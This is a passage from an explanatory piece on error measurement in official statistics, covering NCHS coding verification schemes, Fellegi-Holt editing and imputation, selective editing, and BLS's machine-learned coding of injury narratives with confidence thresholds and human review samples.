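The last figure is the lowest because it counts only errors on which two coders disagreed. The production coder and the sample coder agreed on 25,897 of 27,952 codes, leaving 2,055 for the expert to settle. She found the production coder wrong on 852 of these, an error rate of 3.05% across all the codes. Counting her judgements on all the codes raised the rate to 4.11%. So about a quarter of the errors she found were in codes that both coders had agreed on, which a check of disagreements alone would have missed.

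The three-way scheme came closer but still missed about an eighth of the error. In 2,556 cases, two of the three coders agreed on a code and outvoted the third. In 17.6% of these cases, the independent expert accepted only the outvoted coder's code, so the scheme counted one error against the coder who was right and none against the two who were wrong. The scheme overcounted errors when all three coders disagreed, because it counted an error against each of them even though the expert usually accepted at least one of their codes, but there were only 194 such cases.

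These results partly support the staff's suspicion about good coders. A good coder outvoted by two other good coders was right 15.7% of the time, compared with 9.3% for a poor coder outvoted by two good ones. The scheme nevertheless made both groups look better than they were, because coders who voted with a wrong majority were not charged with an error. On average, this lowered a good coder's measured error rate by about 0.4 percentage points and a poor coder's by about 0.8.

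### Why dependent verification did so well

The dependent verifiers found only 811 of the production coders' 1,180 errors, or 69%, and marked 357 correct codes as wrong. Because these two kinds of mistake nearly cancelled out, the verifiers appeared to have done best of all, with their work giving an error rate of 4.24% before any adjustment, close to the independent expert's 4.27%.

In earlier studies, dependent verifiers had hardly ever marked a correct code as wrong, because it is easy to go along with the first coder. Without the 357 correct codes marked as wrong in this study, the 811 errors the verifiers found would have given an error rate of about 2.9%.

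Harris and French attribute the false charges partly to the study's rules. When NCHS used dependent verification in 1973, a verifier could change a doubtful code to one she preferred without charging the first coder with an error. In the study, every change counted as an error. The researchers discovered this difference only after the work was finished, and estimated from the experts' answers that it had added 156 errors. Removing these lowered the rate to 3.67%.

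That adjustment doesn't account for the verifiers' other advantage, which was knowing that researchers would examine their work. In 1973, almost nobody had reviewed it. Coders could earn substantial cash awards for high output, and a verifier had to retype a record only if she changed something. In the study, the verifiers worked without output targets. The 3.67% is therefore probably still higher than dependent verification would have produced in ordinary conditions.

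The routine figures support the same conclusion. The measured error rate was 2.5% for 1973, when NCHS used dependent verification, and 3.2% for 1974, when it used the three-way scheme. The staff and instructions were virtually identical in both years, so coders probably made errors at about the same rate and the three-way scheme found more of them.

Harris and French doubted that an office could reproduce the study's conditions every day. It would have to take its best coders off production, remove the time pressure that usually leads offices to choose dependent verification, and pay somebody to check the verifiers, and these measures would use up most of the savings.

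### When more than one code is acceptable

The three-way scheme assumes that each condition has one right code. Bad handwriting, poor microfilm, conditions written on the wrong line and vague instructions could all make more than one code acceptable, so the experts were allowed to list several. At least one of the two experts did this for 684 certificates, but both did for only 114 of these, so even the best coders often disagreed about which certificates were ambiguous.

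Majority votes were much less reliable on these 684 certificates. When two coders outvoted a third, the independent expert accepted the outvoted code in 41% of cases, including 20% in which she accepted both codes. On certificates where each expert gave a single answer, she accepted the outvoted code in only 16% of cases.

To find which codes caused the trouble, Harris and French calculated an "index of confusion" for each:

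I = M / (M + U)

M is the number of ambiguous cases in which the code was one of the options, and U is the number of times it was the only answer. A code that was an option in three ambiguous cases and the only answer nine times has an index of 0.25. Of the 157 codes that appeared in at least three ambiguous cases, 53 scored 0.25 or higher, and nearly all of those were rare. Coders probably had little practice with these rare codes, and a few errors could badly distort their counts, as with the small groups in the 1840 census.

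The true error rate could be somewhat higher than 4.27%. The independent expert's codes originally gave a rate of 5.37%, which the researchers lowered by removing 303 error charges that they judged to be her mistakes. They judged her wrong when at least three of four other coders, including the production coder whose work they were trying to measure, agreed on a different code. If several coders had misread the same instruction, this method would have overruled her even when she was right.

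Fewer of these errors reached the cause-of-death tables. Some conditions on a certificate have no effect on the underlying cause, and a wrong final digit in a code often makes no difference when statisticians group causes. The error rate for the underlying cause was 2.21% at the most detailed level and 1.78% when causes were combined into 281 groups.

### How often a bad lot passes

Missing an eighth of the errors sounds tolerable, but it can have a much larger effect on whether a bad lot passes. Harris, in *An Overview of the Quality Control Program*, describes the plan for death records as a sample of 900 codes, with a limit of 45 errors. If p is the true error rate and the errors are independent of each other, the probability of passing is the chance of finding between 0 and 45 errors:

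P(pass) = Σ<sub>k=0</sub><sup>45</sup> C(900, k) p<sup>k</sup>(1 − p)<sup>900−k</sup>

C(900, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 900 codes are wrong. A sample from a lot with a 6% error rate will contain 54 errors on average, so the lot should usually fail, but it passes about 11% of the time.

This assumes that the check finds every error in the sample. In the 1980 study, the three-way scheme measured an error rate of 3.75%, which was 88% of the best estimate of 4.27%. If it finds only 88% of the errors in a lot with a 6% error rate, the measured rate averages 5.28%, and the expected number of errors in the sample falls from 54 to about 47.5. That is just above the limit, and the lot now passes about 39% of the time. The chance may be higher still, because errors are not independent. One confusing certificate can produce several, which makes the number in a sample vary more.

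If the verifier missed half the errors, the plan would be almost useless. A lot with a 6% error rate would appear to have a 3% rate and would nearly always pass. A lot with a 10% error rate would still pass slightly more than half the time.

In 1982, NCHS switched to a cheaper system. One verifier coded a sample independently, and an adjudicator settled any differences from the production coder's work. Harris justified dropping the third coder by pointing out that all three had agreed on about 90% of codes in the earlier study, and that the independent expert had accepted 98.5% of those. NCHS also cut the sample for death records to 90 codes, with a limit of seven errors. Harris compared how often lots would pass under the two plans, assuming a perfect check:

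| True error rate | 900 codes, up to 45 errors | 90 codes, up to 7 errors |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 94% | 97% |
| 6% | 11% | 83% |
| 10% | almost never | 30% |

The change cut the staff time spent checking NCHS's three main medical coding operations by 75%. Harris thought the extra risk acceptable because the measured error rate had averaged 3% or less in each of the previous few years, so very bad lots should be rare. However, an overall decline in coding quality would take longer to detect with the smaller samples.

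The new system also resembled the method that had given the lowest error estimate in the 1980 study, 3.05%, or about 71% of the best estimate. If the new system missed the same proportion of errors in practice, a lot with a 6% error rate would pass about 96% of the time.

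## Rules that flag and repair faulty records

Typing every card twice can't reveal an impossible answer, because both operators will copy it correctly. Finding one requires a rule about which answers can go together. *Selective Editing* (de Waal, 2013) describes how people checked the data by hand for many years, record by record. By 1960 the US Census Bureau had computers that tested answers for consistency and filled in missing ones.

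### The last similar person

If a form in the 1960 census gave no age, the computer copied one from a similar person. According to Social Explorer's documentation of the census, the computer grouped people by sex, race, relationship to the head of the household and marital status. For each group it stored the most recently reported age and gave it to the next person in the group whose age was missing.

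Suppose a white woman who is the wife of a household head reports that she is 34, and the computer stores that age for her group. If the next woman in the group leaves her age blank, the computer records her as 34 too. If the next woman instead reports that she is 51, the computer changes the stored age to 51. The person who supplied the age usually lived in the same neighbourhood as the person who left it blank.

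The copied age is probably wrong for the woman, but the method was meant to get the overall distribution right. Filling every blank with the average age would have produced a false peak at that age. Copying gives the filled ages about the same spread as the reported ones, but only if people who leave their age blank resemble those who answer. If older wives were more likely to skip the question, the filled ages would be too low, and no consistency rule would detect the error, because 34 is a possible age for a wife.

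A long run of blanks is a bigger problem, because the computer keeps using the same stored age until someone reports a new one. The Bureau therefore set a tolerance, a maximum number of computer-filled answers for each area. If an area exceeded it, staff rejected the data, checked the original forms for the cause, and then corrected and reprocessed the data where necessary and feasible. With a tolerance of 5%, for example, staff would check the forms for an area of 1,000 people if the computer had filled in 200 ages, but not if it had filled in 20.

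A tolerance for the number of answers the computer fills in doesn't measure whether those answers are right. It also depends on a complete count, and the 1960 records of computer changes were incomplete. The computer classified everyone coded as a wife as female and married, and every head with a wife present as male and married, whatever the form said. It kept no record of the resulting changes to sex or marital status. The published figures on filled answers also left out 0.2% of the population, for whom the computer had copied the answers of a substitute household. The figures therefore understated how much of the data came from the computer.

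### Changing as few answers as possible

Early systems often had separate rules for finding faults and for repairing them. A repair could then break another rule, so the data might go back and forth between the computer and the clerks several times. Ivan Fellegi of Statistics Canada and David Holt of the University of Southampton solved this in 1976 by deriving the repairs from the fault-finding rules. Their paper appears in full in the United Nations' *Statistical Data Editing* (1994).

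Fellegi and Holt thought an office should go back to the form or the respondent whenever it could, to avoid "manufacturing" data. Online forms have made this easier. In Scotland's 2022 census, 89% of people who responded did so online, and the form reminded them if they tried to skip a mandatory question and let them review their answers, according to Scotland's Census. Fellegi and Holt's method is for the faulty records that remain when an office has no time or money to ask again.

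Each rule in their system is a forbidden combination of answers. One of their examples has two rules:

1. A person aged 0 to 14 can't be married, divorced, widowed or separated.
2. The spouse of the household head can't be single, divorced, widowed or separated.

Now take a record that gives a person's age as 12, marital status as married and relationship as spouse of the head. It breaks rule 1, which involves age and marital status, so either answer might seem a reasonable one to change. But only one of these changes works:

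| Change | Rule 1 | Rule 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Broken | Satisfied |
| Marital status to single | Satisfied | Broken |
| Marital status to divorced, widowed or separated | Broken | Broken |
| Age to 15 or over | Satisfied | Satisfied |

In Fellegi and Holt's method, the computer works out in advance what the rules imply, because trying every change would be slow on a form with dozens of questions. Rule 1 means anyone under 15 must be single, and rule 2 means a spouse can't be single. Together they imply a third rule, that nobody under 15 can be a spouse. The 12-year-old's record breaks this rule as well as rule 1, and age is the only answer involved in both.

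Fellegi and Holt proved that once the computer has all the necessary implied rules, it can make a record satisfy every rule by changing any set of answers that includes at least one from each broken rule. It looks for the smallest such set.

Making the fewest changes keeps as much of the reported data as possible. If errors are rare, it is also more likely to find the real mistake. Suppose each answer has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The chance that only the age is wrong is 1% × 99% × 99%, or about 0.98%. The chance that marital status and relationship are both wrong and the age is right is 1% × 1% × 99%, or about 0.01%. An error in the age alone is therefore about 99 times as likely.

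This argument fails when one mistake affects several answers. If a firm swaps its revenue and cost figures, it has made one mistake, but repairing it means changing two answers. *A generalized Fellegi-Holt paradigm for automatic error localization* proposes counting repair operations instead of changed answers, so that a swap can count as one operation.

Statisticians can also give more weight to answers they consider more reliable, and have the computer minimise the total weight of the answers it changes. Suppose age has a weight of 3, and marital status and relationship have a weight of 1 each. Changing the 12-year-old's age gives a total of 3, but changing the other two answers gives a total of only 2. The computer therefore changes those two, and the record now describes an unmarried child instead of a married adult or older teenager, even though there is no new information about the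 person.

### Three repairs for one record

Sometimes several repairs are equally small. Another of Fellegi and Holt's examples is a record for a male aged 12 who is married, is the wife of the household head and has an elementary education. It breaks three rules, and no single answer is involved in all of them. The computer can repair it by changing any of three pairs of answers:

| Answers changed | A person who could result |
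|---|---|
| Sex and age | A married woman, the wife of the head |
| Age and relationship | A married man, the husband of the head |
| Marital status and relationship | An unmarried 12-year-old boy, the son of the head |

Fellegi and Holt suggested picking a pair at random, using reliability weights, or taking whichever pair the computer could fill soonest.

To fill in the chosen answers, the computer searches for a donor, a record that satisfies the rules and matches the faulty one on the relevant answers. If it is changing sex and age, it looks for someone recorded as the wife of a head of household who has been married, and copies both answers from her. Copying both from the same person avoids combining two common answers that almost never occur together. Statistics Canada's system filled in the answers one at a time only if it couldn't find a single suitable donor within a reasonable search.

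Unusual households are harder to match with a donor. National Records of Scotland's *Edit and Imputation* describes an earlier Scottish census in which the computer, when it found no donor, first drew a value from a stored set of typical ones. If the record still had no consistent answer and the household had eight people or fewer, the computer replaced the household with one chosen at random from an error-free set. Staff edited each faulty value in the remaining records individually, which was expensive.

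The implied rules can also become too numerous for a computer to generate in advance. Winkler and Chen (2002) describe situations with more than 10<sup>30</sup> distinct patterns of rules and propose faster ways to find approximately the smallest repair.

### Sending people the errors that matter most

Business surveys also need many rules that require sums to agree, such as profit = turnover − total costs. An annual survey of firms' accounts typically has about a hundred variables and at least thirty such rules, according to *The editing of statistical data* (de Waal, Pannekoek and Scholtus, 2011). These are hard rules, which every valid record must satisfy. A soft rule flags something that is only unlikely, such as turnover per employee more than ten times last year's figure. A person then has to find out whether the figure is wrong or the firm had an extraordinary year.

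Some mistakes have a known cause and are easy to repair. If a form asks for thousands of euros and a firm answers in euros, its figures will be 1,000 times too large. De Waal and colleagues recommend having the computer correct these mistakes first, since it can do so reliably at almost no cost.

For the rest, an office can use selective editing, which sends people the records whose suspected errors would change the published total most. A simple score is:

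score = survey weight × |reported value − expected value| / estimated total

The survey weight is the number of firms that this one represents, and the expected value often comes from the firm's previous return. Suppose the estimated turnover of an industry is £1 billion, and three firms report more than expected:

| Firm | Reported | Expected | Survey weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | £60,000,000 | £50,000,000 | 1 | 1.0% |
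| B | £900,000 | £300,000 | 50 | 3.0% |
| C | £500,000 | £50,000 | 10 | 0.45% |

Firm C's figure looks the strangest, at ten times what the office expected, and may well have an extra zero. But even if it is wrong, it adds only £4.5 million to the total. Firm B's unexpected £600,000 counts fifty times and adds £30 million, so a person should look at B first, then A, then C. If the office reviews only scores above 0.5%, the computer handles C without human review.

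A high score doesn't show that a figure is wrong, since B may really have tripled its turnover. Many scores therefore also include a measure of suspicion. *Selective Editing Using Contamination Model* (2022) found in a trial that grading suspicion on a continuous scale worked better than marking each value as suspicious or not.

A low score can also be misleading. If a firm repeats last year's mistake, the reported and expected values agree and the score is zero. Small errors can also add up. If forty firms each push the total up by 0.2%, they all fall below a threshold of 0.5%, but together they raise the total by 8%. Errors in opposite directions would partly cancel out.

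For these reasons, de Waal and colleagues add a final check of the totals and the distribution of values once most of the returns are in. They also point out that selective editing is less useful in surveys of people, because one person usually affects the total about as much as another. In business surveys, one very large firm can affect the total more than thousands of small ones.

### How much of the checking was unnecessary

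Statistics Canada defines over-editing as further editing that has a negligible effect on the final estimates. Leopold Granquist of Statistics Sweden, writing in the same United Nations volume, blamed it on too many checks with limits that were too narrow. Many of his office's business surveys flagged every figure that had changed by more than 10% since the previous survey. Clerks had to examine each one, although many of the errors were small or cancelled out.

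In 1985 the office built a new checking system for its monthly survey of deliveries and orders, with limits based on the staff's long experience. The first run produced so many error messages that the staff had neither the resources nor the energy to deal with them. They switched to a list of the 15 returns with the greatest effect on a total. A clerk corrected a return on the screen, saw immediately how the total changed, and carried on until further corrections made no difference to the total.

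Granquist put the saving from this method at 50% to 75% of the checking work, but nobody had run a trial to compare it with the old system. The office did run trials on its monthly survey of employment and wages, which covered about 3,000 workplaces. The alternative method first looked for suspicious totals in 89 industry groups, then checked individual returns only within those groups. The trials used real returns from two months:

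| | First month, usual method | First month, alternative | Second month, usual method | Second month, alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns flagged | 435 | 274 | 389 | 225 |
| Errors found | 205 | 76 | 110 | 50 |

The alternative cut the number of flagged returns by 37% in the first month and 42% in the second. Clerks also found far fewer errors with it, both in total and per flagged return. In the first month, they found 47 errors per 100 flagged returns with the usual method and 28 with the alternative. The case for the alternative therefore depends on whether the missed errors had much effect on the published figures, and Granquist concluded that they had little.

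His conclusion that the method cut checking by 35% to 80% without any loss of quality is a little too strong. In the trial with the largest reduction, nearly 80%, the loss of quality was slightly higher than before. A few large errors got through because their groups' totals didn't look suspicious. A simple check with very wide limits would have caught them.

The trials also tested mainly whether the alternative found the errors that the usual method had found. They give little information about errors that both methods missed, or about correct figures that clerks had replaced with wrong ones. In a preliminary experiment, the alternative found two serious errors that the usual method had missed, in data that clerks had already finished checking.

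De Waal and colleagues cite several later studies, including one by Granquist and John Kovar in 1997, as showing that it is usually enough to correct the most influential errors. This applies to the published totals, but errors that hardly change the national total may still affect a researcher who studies individual firms or an official who wants figures for a small town.

### Who sets the rules, and what a wrong rule does

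Specialists in the subject of a survey usually write its rules. Fellegi and Holt asked them to state each rule as a forbidden combination of answers, so that they could add or drop rules without anyone rewriting the program. The specialists could then review the implied rules before any data arrived. If an implied rule was unreasonable, at least one of the rules that implied it had to be wrong. The computer could also detect rules that together excluded an answer the form allowed.

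An office can then try the rules on a sample of records. Fellegi and Holt's system could log which rules each record broke and which records broke each rule, and it could keep the original answers to compare with the repaired ones. If an unusually large share of records broke one rule, the specialists had reason to suspect the rule, the interviewers' work, or a question that people couldn't answer properly.

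Limits for soft rules need similar tuning. At Statistics Sweden, widening and coordinating the limits in the wages survey had halved the checking work before the trials began, reportedly with no drop in quality. The second month's trial showed that the alternative method's limits were too narrow. Wider limits would have flagged 134 returns, about a third as many as the usual method flagged.

An office can also calculate limits from the data. Suppose the middle half of firms report between 95% and 110% of last month's figure, with a median of 102%. A limit of 10% either way would flag about a quarter of all firms for increases alone. The office could instead place each limit three times as far from the median as the edge of the middle half on the same side. The lower limit would be 102 − 3 × 7 = 81%, and the upper limit 102 + 3 × 8 = 126%. A person still has to choose the multiple. The Hidiroglou-Berthelot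 method, which Statistics Canada uses, refines this calculation to account for small firms' figures varying more than large firms' figures.

A wrong rule damages every record that meets its conditions, as the fault in ONS's coding of heart disease deaths did. The 1960 rule that recorded every household head with a wife as male would now change the recorded sex of every female head who correctly reported having a wife, and the altered records would then pass the check.

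A rule against unlikely answers can do similar damage. Suppose 600 people in a survey of 100,000 workers report working more than 80 hours a week, and 500 of them really do. If the computer treats all 600 answers as errors and replaces them with hours from people who passed the check, it removes 100 mistakes and 500 correct answers. The published table will show that nobody works more than 80 hours. Statistics Canada warns against this kind of bias and advises that a record should be closer to the truth after editing than before.

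One safeguard is to keep an unusual answer but prevent the computer from copying it into anyone else's record. National Records of Scotland gives the example of a retired person under 45, and says offices should document such decisions and publish them for data users.

### Trials of machine learning

Rules are hard to write for some errors. A household that forgets to mention a second home may still give consistent answers. The Bank of Spain's Survey of Household Finances relies on people to find these omissions. Editors read every interview, and the bank asks for a follow-up call if it can't resolve a serious problem from the information it has. This process takes several months.

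Forteza and García-Uribe (2025), in *A Score Function to Prioritize Editing in Household Survey Data*, trained models to predict which households would need a call. They used 12,752 interviews from 2017 and 2020, with about 275 pieces of information on each, including how long the sections took and what the interviewer wrote in the comments. The best model combined many decision trees. The team could send more or fewer interviews to editors by changing the score at which a person had to look. On average, the results on interviews held back from training were:

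| Interviews sent to editors | Share of follow-up cases found | Share of interviews sent that were follow-up cases |
|---|---|---|
| 10.1% | 31.2% | 51.5% |
| 25.3% | 55.9% | 36.8% |
| 40.1% | 71.1% | 29.5% |
| 56.8% | 84.1% | 24.6% |

When the model selects 40% of interviews, it misses nearly three in ten follow-up cases, whereas a random selection of that size would miss about six in ten. In one test on 3,826 interviews, the model sent 2,023 (about 53%) to editors, of which 1,502 were not follow-up cases. It found 521 follow-up cases and missed 115, while a random selection of the same size would have found about 336.

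The model kept most of its accuracy on the 2022 survey, which was not in its training data. Given one interview that led to a follow-up request and one that didn't, it scored the follow-up case higher 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But logistic regression, a much simpler method, reached 72.5%. Most of the benefit seems to come from the information about the interviews, and very little from the more complicated model.

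These tests used the editors' past decisions as the correct answers, but those decisions were not consistent from year to year. Editors marked 21% of interviews for follow-up in 2017 and 12% in 2020, when a different team did the editing and interviewers worked by telephone because of the pandemic. A model trained on these decisions may reproduce the editors' habits as well as their knowledge. Puts, Salgado and Daas (2024), in *Leveraging Machine Learning for Official Statistics*, argue that most errors from faulty training data will become bias when an office applies the model to new data.

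The trials that UNECE collected in 2021 had mixed results. ONS trained a model on a quarter of its Living Costs and Food Survey to find income records that clerks would need to correct, and tested it on another quarter. UNECE reported that the model could predict these records with high confidence, and expected it to make editing much faster. It was less clear that the model would save money, because ONS would still need clerks to correct records, experts to maintain the model, and a regularly updated gold-standard dataset to retrain it.

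Machine learning did not clearly improve imputation. At VITO, a Belgian research organisation, no single machine-learning method beat a very simple one, although averaging several looked promising. Italy's statistics office found that a neural network and its existing statistical model gave similar results overall. The network was slightly more accurate for individual records, but the existing model was better for small groups such as people with doctorates. Germany's statistics office thought it was too early to recommend general use of any method it had tested.

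UNECE concluded that an office should adopt machine learning only where it improves on both the current method and simpler statistical ones. A model can flag a suspicious record, but UNECE wants a subject expert to decide whether to correct it and to answer for that decision. A person should also set the threshold for review and answer for that choice. In ONS's current method for business surveys, documented in *Selective Editing in Python*, staff must supply the threshold and other inputs before the program can select the returns that a person will see.

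## Machine-learned coding and the cases sent to a person

Machine learning has taken over much more of the work in coding than in editing. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) began using it with the 2014 round of its annual Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses. Employers describe about 300,000 cases in their own words, and BLS assigns each case separate codes for the worker's occupation, the nature of the injury, the part of the body, the event that caused the injury and its source (the object or substance that did the harm). Some cases also get a code for a secondary source.

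*Artificial Intelligence in Data Processing* (Measure, 2013) gives the example of a janitor who slips on a wet gym floor while mopping it and fractures an arm. The coder has to pick "janitor" from 840 occupation codes, "fall" from 440 event codes and "floor" from 1,400 source codes. Alexander Measure, a BLS economist who led some of the automation, estimated that a case took a person about five minutes. At that rate, 300,000 cases take 25,000 hours. His *Automated Coding of Worker Injury Narratives* gives the same yearly figure for the initial coding, which excludes the many additional hours that staff spent finding and correcting errors.

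### How often the human coders were right

Kaplan (2021) puts human accuracy at 54% to 82%, depending on the code, in *Submission of Materials for the Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses (SOII)*, a plan for an experiment on showing coders the computer's suggestions. Kaplan cites Measure's study, where the range is slightly lower, from 47.6% for the event to 80.0% for the part of the body. In that study, trained coders recoded 1,000 cases without seeing the codes that BLS had already assigned and reviewed. A coder was marked right if the new code matched the old one, so these figures measure agreement. If the old code was wrong, a coder who chose the correct code was marked wrong.

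BLS then built a gold standard from 1,000 cases in the 2011 survey, as Measure (2017), in *Deep neural networks for worker injury autocoding*, describes. Three experts in different regions coded each case from scratch, without seeing the original codes or discussing the case. On average, two experts agreed only 70.4% of the time, so experts in the national office settled the disagreements. Against these final codes, the accuracy of the old manual process and of two machine-learning models was:

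| Code | Manual process | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 68.3% | 75.0% | 78.6% |
| Nature of injury | 80.4% | 88.3% | 91.1% |
| Part of body | 84.4% | 88.4% | 91.9% |
| Event | 52.4% | 61.3% | 69.8% |
| Source | 62.8% | 66.7% | 75.8% |

BLS compared the neural network with a manual process that included automatic consistency checks and later reviews by other staff. Across all six codes, the neural network made an estimated 39% fewer errors than the manual process, but it still miscoded about three in ten events. Some errors may be unavoidable, for example when an employer writes "firefighter/paramedic", which names two occupations.

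Overall accuracy also depends mostly on common codes. Measure calculated another score that gives every code equal weight, rare or common, and penalises both missed cases and wrong assignments. For occupation, the neural network again did better than the manual process, scoring 56.0 out of 100 compared with 46.4. But someone studying injuries in a rare occupation should trust the codes much less than the overall accuracy of 78.6% suggests.

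### From past codes to a score

If BLS had used hand-written rules, one that assigned the janitor code whenever the job title contained "janitor" would have missed most of the janitors and cleaners in the 2011 survey. Those 10,325 cases had more than 2,000 different job titles, and over 80% of the cases had a title with neither "janitor" nor "cleaner" in it. The Census Bureau had once tried both rules and machine learning for coding industry and occupation. The rules took 192 person-months to build, while the machine-learning system took four and was more accurate.

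The first BLS models used logistic regression. From cases that people have already coded, the program estimates how strongly each word, pair of words or other detail points to each code. These estimates are called weights. For a new case, it adds up the weights for each code and turns the totals into probabilities:

P(code) = e<sup>total for that code</sup> / sum of e<sup>total</sup> over all codes

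Suppose the job title is "assistant mechanic" and there are only three possible codes. The weights for the two words add up to 0 for code A, 1.61 for code B and 2.64 for code C. Raising e to these powers gives about 1, 5 and 14, which add up to 20. Dividing each by 20 gives probabilities of 5%, 25% and 70%, so the program picks C with a score of 70%.

BLS accepts that code without human review only if the score is above a confidence threshold. The program would assign C if the threshold were 60%, but a person would code the case if it were 80%.

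A model trained on human codes can be more accurate than the people who assigned them, probably because isolated mistakes partly cancel out. If 70 of 100 past cases with the same description have the right code, and the other 30 are spread across ten wrong ones, the right code easily gets the highest score. But if most of the 100 share the same mistake, the model will learn it.

### The share coded by machine

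BLS moved gradually, starting with about a quarter of occupation codes and no others. By the 2019 survey, the machine was assigning some codes of all six kinds. The figures for occupation come from BLS's *Percent of SOII codes automatically assigned by survey year*, and the models from BLS's *Automated Coding of Injury and Illness Data*:

| Survey year | Occupation codes assigned by machine | Model |
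|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 26% | Logistic regression |
| 2015 | 60% | Logistic regression |
| 2016 | 75% | Logistic regression |
| 2017 | 77% | Logistic regression |
| 2018 | 86% | Neural network |
| 2019 | 90% | Neural network |
| 2020 | 65% | Neural network |
| 2021 | 81% | Transformer |
| 2022 | 83% | Transformer |
| 2023 | 89% | Transformer |

BLS had estimated 91% for 2018, but the final figure was 86%. The neural network introduced that year builds each word from its letters, which helps with misspellings, and accounts for word order. The transformer is a newer kind of neural network whose basic design is also used in large language models.

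For 2023, the machine assigned 81% of all codes. This share measures how much work people no longer do, not how accurate the codes are. BLS could raise it to 100% by setting the threshold at zero. Some of the saved time has gone into other checks. Measure told Nextgov that staff had more time to review codes and to contact companies whose answers they needed (*How the Bureau of Labor Statistics is Ditching Hand-coding Data*, 2019).

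### Where to set the threshold

Raising the threshold sends more cases to people, which improves the data only if people code those extra cases more accurately than the machine does. Measure's *Autocoding the Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses* describes how to find the best threshold with a gold standard. For each possible threshold, the office combines the machine's codes for cases above it with human codes for the rest, then counts the errors against the gold standard.

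Suppose an office has 1,000 gold-standard cases, which both the machine and ordinary coders have coded:

| Machine's score | Cases | Machine wrong | People wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | 500 | 15 | 75 |
| 70% to 90% | 200 | 40 | 50 |
| 50% to 70% | 150 | 60 | 50 |
| Under 50% | 150 | 105 | 75 |

The machine is much better on the cases with high scores, and people are better on those with low scores. Combining the two gives:

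| Threshold | Cases sent to people | Total errors |
|---|---|---|
| None, machine codes everything | 0 | 220 |
| 50% | 150 | 190 |
| 70% | 300 | 180 |
| 90% | 500 | 190 |
| People code everything | 1,000 | 250 |

The best threshold is 70%. If the office raises it to 90%, it pays people to code another 200 cases, and they get 50 wrong, ten more than the machine would have. Sending every case to people adds a further 60 errors.

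The office might still reasonably choose a threshold of 50%. Raising it to 70% doubles the human work and removes only ten errors, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance in a sample of 1,000. If the office picks the threshold with the fewest errors and then quotes the error rate from the same cases, it will tend to understate the system's error rate. It would need a separate set of cases for a fair estimate.

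This method works only if a higher score means the code is more likely to be right. Measure found that the predicted probabilities at BLS were close to the true ones, so about 90% of codes with a score of 90% should be correct. The threshold that minimises total errors can still be wrong for a rare code. If the machine does badly on 20 unusual cases with high scores, its good results on hundreds of ordinary cases will outweigh those errors in the total.

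### Holding back a sample

A threshold that works this year may not work next year, since employers start to use new words and work changes. Nobody looks at the cases above the threshold, so errors there can grow unnoticed. Measure advised holding back a sample of cases and continually reassessing the machine on them. The sample has to be random, and the people coding it shouldn't see the machine's answer, or they will be dependent verifiers with the weaknesses that Statistics Sweden found.

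If a random sample of n cases has an error rate p, the margin of error at the usual 95% level is:

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With 400 cases and an error rate of 10%, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9/400), or about 3 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 7% and 13%. Halving the margin would take four times as many cases.

Spotting a decline is harder than measuring one year, because both years' figures are uncertain. If 10% of sampled codes are wrong one year and 12% the next, with 400 cases sampled each year, the margin of error on the difference is more than 4 points. The office can't tell whether anything has changed, although a real rise of 2 points in 300,000 cases would mean 6,000 more wrong codes. It would need to sample about 1,900 cases a year to bring that margin down to 2 points.

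The office could probably spare the time for that. Three experts spending five minutes on each of 1,900 cases would need 475 hours in total, less than 2% of the 25,000 hours that manual coding took. Settling their disagreements would take some more time.

Using one ordinary coder instead of a panel would save money but make the result harder to interpret. Suppose the machine is wrong in 10% of cases and the coder in 20%, independently of each other. They will disagree in at least 26% of cases, mostly because of the coder's mistakes. If the machine's error rate then doubled to 20%, disagreement would rise to at least 32%, an increase that an office could easily attribute to a change of coder.

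Even a large sample provides little information about rare codes. A code that applies to 1% of cases will appear about four times in a sample of 400. The machine could miscode all of them with little effect on the overall error rate.

*Application of Machine Learning to Auto-Code Injury Data in the e-CHIRPP System* describes a similar arrangement for injuries that Canadian hospitals report. The software selects random cases for staff to verify, at a rate that the programme's managers decide. Staff also review cases with low scores, and their answers help to retrain the model.

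### When fewer human codes remain

As the machine codes more cases, people produce fewer of the codes needed to train and test it. If people code the occupation in 11% of 300,000 cases a year, they still produce 33,000 codes. But these are the difficult cases, and a model trained mainly on them would have few ordinary examples to learn from. The office can add older codes to the training data, but those don't cover new jobs or new words.

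Suppose employers begin to write "picker" for people who collect orders in a warehouse, but nearly all the pickers in the training data worked on farms. The machine might give the warehouse workers a farm code with a score of 95%, and no person would see these cases. If the office then added the machine's codes to its training data, the next model would be trained on thousands more examples of the same mistake.

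Having people review the machine's codes before reusing them helps only partly, because reviewers tend to leave wrong codes unchanged. The 1.3 million cases that BLS used to develop and test its neural network included some that a machine had coded and a person had reviewed. A random 5% of all cases, sent to people regardless of score, would be a better source of new codes. At five minutes a case, this would take 1,250 hours a year.

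BLS could see the change from Covid-19 coming, so for the 2020 survey, people coded every case that mentioned "covid" or "corona". As a result, the machine's share of occupation codes fell from 90% to 65%. BLS then added these cases to the training data, and the machine's share of all codes reached about 92% for 2021 and 2022. This worked because BLS staff knew which words to look for, but they would have no such warning of a gradual change in how employers describe a job.

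A new classification makes many old codes obsolete at once. In 2017 Measure warned that new systems for occupations and injuries might force BLS back to manual coding until it had enough new examples. When the 2023 survey adopted a new injury classification, BLS converted its old training codes instead, but some didn't convert cleanly. The share of codes assigned by machine fell from 95% to 72% for the nature of the injury but rose from 83% to 89% for occupation.

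When the share of cases coded by machine falls, the office can at least see that something has changed. This happened at Insee, France's statistics office, with the older program it used to code new businesses. The program matched each description against a file of examples and left it to a person if nothing matched. According to Insee's *Classification of business activities by machine learning* (2026), descriptions such as "bakery" gave way to long, misspelled sentences when companies began to register through a single online portal. The share coded automatically dropped to 30%, and the staff were overwhelmed.

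The machine-learning model that replaced the program always produces an answer, even for a description unlike any in its training data. Insee therefore kept a manual check for weak predictions. Without this check, the same change in the descriptions might have increased errors instead of creating a visible backlog.

### Coding a shopping diary

BLS launched another automatic coder in 2024, for a survey in which households record their purchases in diaries. The survey helps set the weights in the Consumer Price Index. It produces about 30,000 entries a month, which two agencies used to code with several layers of manual review, according to *Automated Coding Approaches Using Machine Learning in the U.S. Consumer Expenditure Diary* (2025).

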